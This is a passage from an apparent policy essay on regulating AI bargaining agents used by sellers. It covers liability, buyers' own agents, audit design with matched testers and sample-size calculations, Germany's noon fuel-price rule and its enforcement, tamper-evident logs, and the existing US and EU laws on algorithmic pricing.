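The seller would choose the agent that demands €50, but the marketplace would prefer the accommodating one, because a lost sale costs it far more than a slightly lower price. The marketplace's interests change if it also sells its own products or provides its own agents, since it can profit by steering buyers toward them. Sellers may leave for a marketplace without the rule, so this approach works best where buyers are concentrated on one marketplace.

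Liability could make defection expensive after the fact. Suppose a defector in the two-firm game must pay a fine of 20 on discovery, equal to four months' profit under mutual restraint. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a defector's profit of 7, the fine extends the tolerable delay in discovery from seven months to 13. A fine is less useful if the firm expects to escape discovery altogether.

The law has not settled who should pay when an agent causes harm. Under negligence, responsibility could fall on the person who delegated a decision to the agent or on someone who acted on its output. Under strict liability, the firms that develop or deploy the agent would pay regardless of fault. Shahidi and colleagues consider the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which extends to software and its updates, the most advanced attempt to deal with these problems. But the directive covers harm such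 as injury, damaged property and lost data. A buyer who paid €10 too much for a laptop would have no claim, so a regulator would need to rely on consumer law or write a specific rule.

### Giving people agents of their own

All these measures push sellers to act against their immediate interests. If the buyer has her own agent, that agent works for the person who needs protection. Developers of buyers' agents can then attract customers by getting them better deals, so competition works in the buyer's favour.

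The price estimates from Project Deal suggest how much this could help. When only the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. When the buyer switches too, it falls by $2.45, leaving it 23 cents higher than when both used Haiku. The two upgrades roughly cancel out, at least between these models. The buyer therefore needs an agent about as good as the seller's, even if neither side gains much once both have upgraded.

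An agent can also withhold facts that would weaken the buyer's position if the seller knew them. Shahidi and colleagues compare this with Disney's anonymous purchases of land for Walt Disney World, which kept the owners from learning who was buying and raising their prices. A laptop buyer's agent could avoid revealing that she needs the laptop by Monday. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to be less swayed than people by advertising and by website designs that nudge shoppers toward a particular choice.

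However, the way an agent is funded can bring back the conflict of interest. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents may be free and supported by advertising, or developers may offer a limited free version alongside a full paid one. A developer that earns money from sellers' advertisements has a reason to make its agent favour those sellers. A limited free version would put poorer buyers in the position of the people represented by Haiku, who got worse prices without realising it. In Anthropic's survey, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but they worked for an AI company.

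Buyers' agents also have a harder job than sellers' agents. Someone selling a home mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about light, parks, the age of the building and other things she has never put into words. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. A good price doesn't help much if the agent buys the wrong thing, so the buyer should approve the item before the agent commits to it. Approval takes time, and a seller's agent could press for a quick decision unless its offer stays open.

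A marketplace may block buyers' agents, as eBay's restrictions show, or give them slower or poorer access than its own agents. A regulator could require any marketplace that lets sellers use agents to admit buyers' agents on the same terms. Otherwise, the buyer may have to choose between bargaining alone and using an agent from a company that earns money from the seller.

Two stubborn agents can also block a deal that would suit both owners. So even if both sides have strong agents, they still need a common standard, such as an independently published price that both agents accept when they can't agree.

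A regulator could require sellers who use agents to pay for buyers' access to an independent agent of comparable quality. The seller should not choose that agent, and its quality should be judged by the prices it obtains in test negotiations, since Liang and Xu's results showed that a model's name or general capability is a poor guide. Some buyers will prefer to bargain for themselves or will be unable to use an agent, and they will still depend on the rules that bind the seller's side.

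## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

Rules for sellers' agents protect buyers only if someone can tell when an agent breaks them. Buyers find this hard because each sees only her own conversation and rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept. A regulator, a marketplace or a consumer group therefore has to check compliance, and some rules are much easier to check than others.

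### What an outsider can observe under each rule

An inspector who knows both sides' limits can detect a breach of a fixed-split rule from the price. If the seller's floor is €400 and the buyer would pay up to €500, a 50/50 rule sets the price at €450, so charging €460 breaks it. But a seller who claims that its floor is €420 can charge €460 and appear to comply, so the inspector also needs the wholesale invoice to check the floor. A published price is easier to check because, if it is €450, one receipt for €460 proves a breach.

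An agent may break the rules only occasionally, though, because a language model doesn't respond the same way every time. If an agent overcharges in one conversation out of a hundred, an inspector needs 299 test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

To check compliance with a revision cap, the inspector needs timestamped offers. One transcript is enough to show that an agent raised its price during a conversation. To detect a change between conversations, she has to replay the same conversations on two dates and compare the average prices.

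Accommodation is the hardest to detect. A price of €440 may come from an agent that deliberately gives up €20, or from a seller who couldn't have got more. To tell these apart, the inspector can compare how the agent treats a private buyer with how it treats a dealer, or with how a version that only maximises profit treats the same private buyer. But a seller could pass the dealer comparison by charging dealers more instead of charging private buyers less.

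### How Germany enforced its noon rule

German petrol stations are unusually easy to monitor because they must report each change in their standard petrol and diesel prices to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt within five minutes, and the public can see the prices online. This allowed the consumer service Mehr-Tanken to check whether stations were following the rule that they may raise prices only at noon. *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (dpa, 2026) reports that 2,995 of 15,240 stations broke the rule between 1 April and 11 May, about 17,000 times in total. The share of offending stations ranged from 8.2 percent in Berlin to 25.6 percent in Bavaria.

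That is nearly one station in five, but most stations obeyed the rule on most days. Breaches occurred on less than 3 percent of the days in the stations' records, even if each breach fell on a different day. The exact total is uncertain, because lifePR's press release on the analysis, *Esso erhöht am häufigsten nach 12:30 Uhr die Preise*, gives the total as 14,340.

Daniel Kaddik, who heads the association of independent stations, blamed a poorly designed law. A new price has to pass through the checkout system, payment terminals, price boards and pumps before it reaches the authorities, and a slow connection or a customer still refuelling can delay it. This may explain many small deviations. But Mehr-Tanken had already excluded everything between 11:30 and 12:30, and lifePR reports only 24 breaches at Aral, Germany's largest chain, compared with 1,479 at bft-branded stations. It also reports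 unusually many illegal increases on 30 April, the day before a fuel tax cut, so that the cut started from a higher price. Technical faults alone would be unlikely to cluster on that day.

The leeway an authority allows greatly affects how many cases it has to examine. According to dpa-AFX's *12-Uhr-Tankregel* (2026), almost 90 percent of recorded deviations nationwide fall between 11:50 and 12:10. An authority that ignores deviations in those 20 minutes has about a tenth as many cases.

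Punishing the breaches took much longer than finding them. The law allows fines of up to €100,000, but the states have to impose them. Rengier and Preetz, two lawyers who had advised an oil company on the law, noted in April that the states had yet to decide which authorities would do so (*Tackling High Fuel Prices*, 2026). In July, Bremen's government was still working out who was responsible there (Rathaus Bremen, *Zustaendigkeit Ordnungswidrigkeiten nach Kraftstoffpreisanpassungsgesetz*, 2026). In a motion titled *Bayerische Tankstellen mogeln am meisten* ("Bavarian petrol stations cheat the most"), the Greens in Bavaria called on the state to name an authority.

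Lower Saxony issued the first penalties, which Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reported on 11 July. According to auto motor und sport's *Verstoß gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*, these were about 1,900 warnings of €55 each, for breaches at around 250 stations in April. The state had ignored the first two days and any increase between 11:59 and 12:30. One company received 30 warnings, totalling €1,650. A station that illegally adds 10 cents a litre earns back €55 after selling 550 litres, about a dozen full tanks. The state's economics minister announced regular fines for breaches from May and said they could rise.

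Other states moved more slowly. In August, Schleswig-Holstein was reviewing more than 21,000 suspected cases, according to Tageblatt's *12-Uhr-Regel nicht eingehalten* (2026). Baden-Württemberg had imposed no fines by 23 September, the Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung reported in *Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Tankregel bisher ohne Folgen* (2026). Brandenburg did not choose an enforcement office until late October, and that office normally deals with rural development and agriculture.

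dpa-AFX reported that Hesse was pursuing 10,813 suspected cases by late November but had opened only 54 proceedings. These numbers are not directly comparable, because an illegal increase for three fuels counts as three suspected cases but one breach. Hesse's first proceedings concerned 40 stations in April, while Mehr-Tanken had counted breaches at more than 200 stations there that month. WNOZ's *Erste Bußgeldverfahren gegen hessische Tankstellenbetreiber* gives several likely reasons for the difference: the state allowed stations two weeks to adjust, tolerated deviations around noon and dropped some cases because of technical faults. It also has no authority over stations when a company in another state sets their prices.

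A regulator of AI agents would also have to decide who is responsible. In Germany it is whoever sets the fuel price, which MOPO's *Schummelei bei 12-Uhr-Regel* says is usually the oil company, not the tenant who runs the station. Lower Saxony's government says in Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Höhere Kraftstoffpreise nur um 12 Uhr* (2026) that it oversees 1,121 stations on this basis, 288 of them outside the state. For a bargaining agent, the equivalent would be the firm that controls its terms, which might be the shop or a software company that rents the same agent to hundreds of shops. Central enforcement would avoid some of the confusion. Lower Saxony had more than seven people working on its cases and wants the federal government to take over enforcement.

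Fuels that stations don't have to report are a closer comparison for private negotiations. Real-time reports make inspections of standard petrol and diesel unnecessary, and the Bundeskartellamt told Auto-Medienportal that it didn't need the many tips it was getting from the public. Lower Saxony mainly depends on drivers' complaints for premium petrol and some kinds of diesel. Those drivers can at least read the price on a board, whereas a laptop buyer who gets a bad offer in a chat can't see what the agent offered anyone else.

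### Testing an agent with matched buyers

Where there is no public record, an inspector has to create one. She can send matched testers, as Ayres and Siegelman did with car dealers. The testers bargain with the same agent over the same laptop, follow the same script and have the same limit of €500. They differ only in the characteristic being tested, which might be whether their account is new or has a long purchase history. The inspector should randomly assign the time of each conversation, because prices may change with the seller's stock.

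Compliance checks need both human and automated testers. Software can repeat a script exactly and hold most of the conversations cheaply. Human testers show whether the agent treats people the same way it treats software, and they make it harder for a seller to detect the test and cheat. Volkswagen cheated this way for years with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

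The number of negotiations needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

Here *d* is the price gap the inspector wants to detect, and σ is the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely prices vary within a group. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no gap, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size *d*. Judging by earlier simulations, a convention is more likely to cost each buyer €5 or €10 than €30, so €5 is a sensible target. With a standard deviation of €20, the formula gives 2 · 7.84 · 400 / 25, or about 250 negotiations per group. Detecting a €10 gap would take about 63 per group, and detecting a €2 gap would take about 1,570.

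Several practical details change these numbers:

| Complication | Negotiations needed to detect a €5 gap |
|---|---|
| None | About 250 per group |
| One in ten negotiations fails and counts as a gain of zero | About 370 per group |
| Each tester holds 25 negotiations | About 550 per group |
| Each tester holds five negotiations | About 300 per group |
| The testers bargain in closely matched pairs | About 125 pairs |

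The row with failures assumes that buyers gain €50 on average when they reach a deal. Leaving failures out would make an agent look fair even if it refused to deal with many members of one group, as long as it gave the others in that group good prices. The rows with repeated testers assume that differences between testers account for 5 percent of the variation in prices, and the last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the prices in each pair. An inspector should estimate these values in a small trial first.

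Detecting a difference in how often deals fail takes more negotiations, about 680 per group to distinguish a failure rate of 15 percent from one of 10 percent. The inspector should also choose her main comparison in advance. If she tests ten unrelated characteristics at the 5 percent level, she has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm even when the agent treats everyone alike.

The comparison between groups can't show that the terms are fair, because an agent that charges everybody €460 passes it. For a fixed-split rule, the inspector also has to compare the average price with the required price. For a revision cap, she can compare about 250 conversations before the suspected change with 250 after it. If the agent may change every two weeks, each set of conversations has to fall within a two-week period.

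Tests can affect an agent that learns from its results. Five hundred testers who haggle hard and never buy anything might teach a small shop's agent that buyers won't pay €450. The inspector can identify the tests once they are over, so that the operator can remove their results before the agent's next permitted update. If she identified them beforehand, the seller could treat them differently.

The less often a regulator audits sellers, the larger the fine has to be. A seller who gains an extra €5 by breaking the rules on each of 1,000 sales a month earns €30,000 in six months. If the regulator audits every seller and each audit has an 80 percent chance of finding a breach, the fine has to exceed €37,500 to make the breach unprofitable on average. If the regulator audits only one seller in ten, the fine has to exceed €375,000.

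### Ways around a revision cap

A seller can follow the wording of a cap while its agent continues to adapt, for example by freezing only the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. A frozen model still reads the conversation, its instructions and any notes from the operator. So it may raise its price because yesterday's notes show that buyers accepted €460, or because today's buyer mentions that she needs the laptop by Monday.

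This is why a freeze has to cover instructions and stored notes too. The agent will still respond to what the buyer writes, but a rule against raising the price within a conversation limits the harm this can do, and so does a fixed formula for how much the agent concedes.

Switching between approved versions has a similar effect. Suppose the regulator has approved two versions, one that usually settles at €450 and another that usually settles at €460. A seller who uses the tougher version only on weekends changes its terms twice a week without altering either version. The simplest remedy is to count each switch as a revision.

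A seller can also spread its strategies over many agents. For example, it might run ten agents whose terms never change, five charging €440 and five charging €460. If buyers are divided evenly among them, the average price is €450. If the seller then directs 80 percent of buyers to the more expensive agents, the average rises to €456. Profitable strategies spread in the same way under the replicator dynamic. A cap on individual agents would not change the seller's overall adaptation rate, so the cap should apply to the average terms across all of a seller's agents. The rules could also require the seller to assign buyers to agents at random.

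### Logs, version registers and agent identifiers

Records can expose these methods sooner than test purchases can. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agents that would link an agent's actions to a person or firm, shape how agents interact, and help detect and remedy harm. Chan and colleagues compare these systems to shared internet protocols such as HTTPS, which secures connections to websites. Three kinds of record would be useful for bargaining agents.

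A *log* would record each offer, its time, the version of the agent that made it, and the instructions and notes the agent had received. A *version register* would list every approved version and when the seller used it. An *agent identifier* would be a code attached to each agent, showing which seller it works for.

| Way around the cap | Log | Version register | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
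| New instructions or notes for a frozen model | Yes | Only if it covers instructions and notes | No |
| Switching between approved versions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directing buyers to tougher agents | Only if the inspector combines the logs of all agents | No | Helps, by linking the agents to one seller |

These entries follow from what each record would contain, since nobody has tested the records on bargaining agents in a market.

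A seller might alter a log before an inspection. To make this detectable, the seller could send the regulator a *hash* of the log every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator could later check that the log was unchanged, without having to read it every day. A hash can't reveal offers that the seller never recorded, so the inspector should also look up her own test conversations in the log. If she held 250 and the log contains only 240, the log is incomplete, and she needs no statistical test to show it.

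The same technique could identify versions in the register, but many sellers can't calculate their model's hash because the model runs on its developer's computers. The developer would have to certify that the model had not changed, and replaying conversations would help check this.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because they contain what buyers wrote about their budgets and deadlines. An inspector usually needs only the offers, times and version numbers. The seller could store the messages separately, delete them after a few months and release them only for a specific investigation. But a private seller like Robb would find it hard to keep such records himself, so the company that provides the agent should be required to keep them.

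### What current law covers

The main new laws on algorithmic pricing mostly deal with coordination between competitors or the use of personal data. None of them requires an even split, a revision cap or accommodation, though some of their methods would suit bargaining agents.

In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement bars the software from using competing landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The 12-month minimum resembles the minimum data age described earlier as a form of revision cap, and the monitor can check a rule that tenants couldn't check themselves. But the settlement binds one company and concerns competitors' data, so it doesn't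 stop a laptop seller's agent from learning from that seller's own 10,000 sales.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that use competitors' data and are used by two or more firms. It bars firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices or terms. The law could become relevant if many shops rent the same bargaining agent and it learns from all their sales. It would not apply to a shop whose agent uses only the shop's own data, even if the agent treats buyers badly.

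Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000. The law doesn't limit the price, and the buyer can't learn from the notice whether she is paying more or less than others. Courts may have to decide whether the law covers an agent that changes its offer because of something the buyer has just written.

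The EU already requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. The planned Digital Fairness Act might go further, but regulators can't rely on it to protect people who bargain with agents until it becomes law. The European Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

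### Who could bring a complaint

Under New York's law, buyers can report a violation, but only the attorney general can enforce it. In California, people who lose money because of an antitrust violation can sue for three times their loss. That helps little if the loss is €10 per laptop, because €30 won't pay for a lawyer. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people, which suits small losses better.

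A law on bargaining agents should let such organisations complain even if they can't name a buyer who lost money, since most victims won't know they are victims. It should also let competitors complain. A shop that keeps to €450 has a good reason to report a rival whose agent secretly charges €460, and it knows the market well enough to notice. The regulator would still have to check each complaint, because competitors could use complaints to harass each other.

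Testers need rights of their own, because they don't intend to buy anything and so lose nothing when they get a bad offer. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available, even though she hadn't wanted to rent one. Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, and the company had violated hers. The white tester, who had received truthful information, couldn't sue on the same basis.

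A law could similarly give everyone who bargains with an AI agent a right to the required terms, whether or not they mean to buy. It should also protect approved inspectors from a marketplace's terms of use. Otherwise, a marketplace could block automated testers under the same kind of rule eBay uses against shopping agents.
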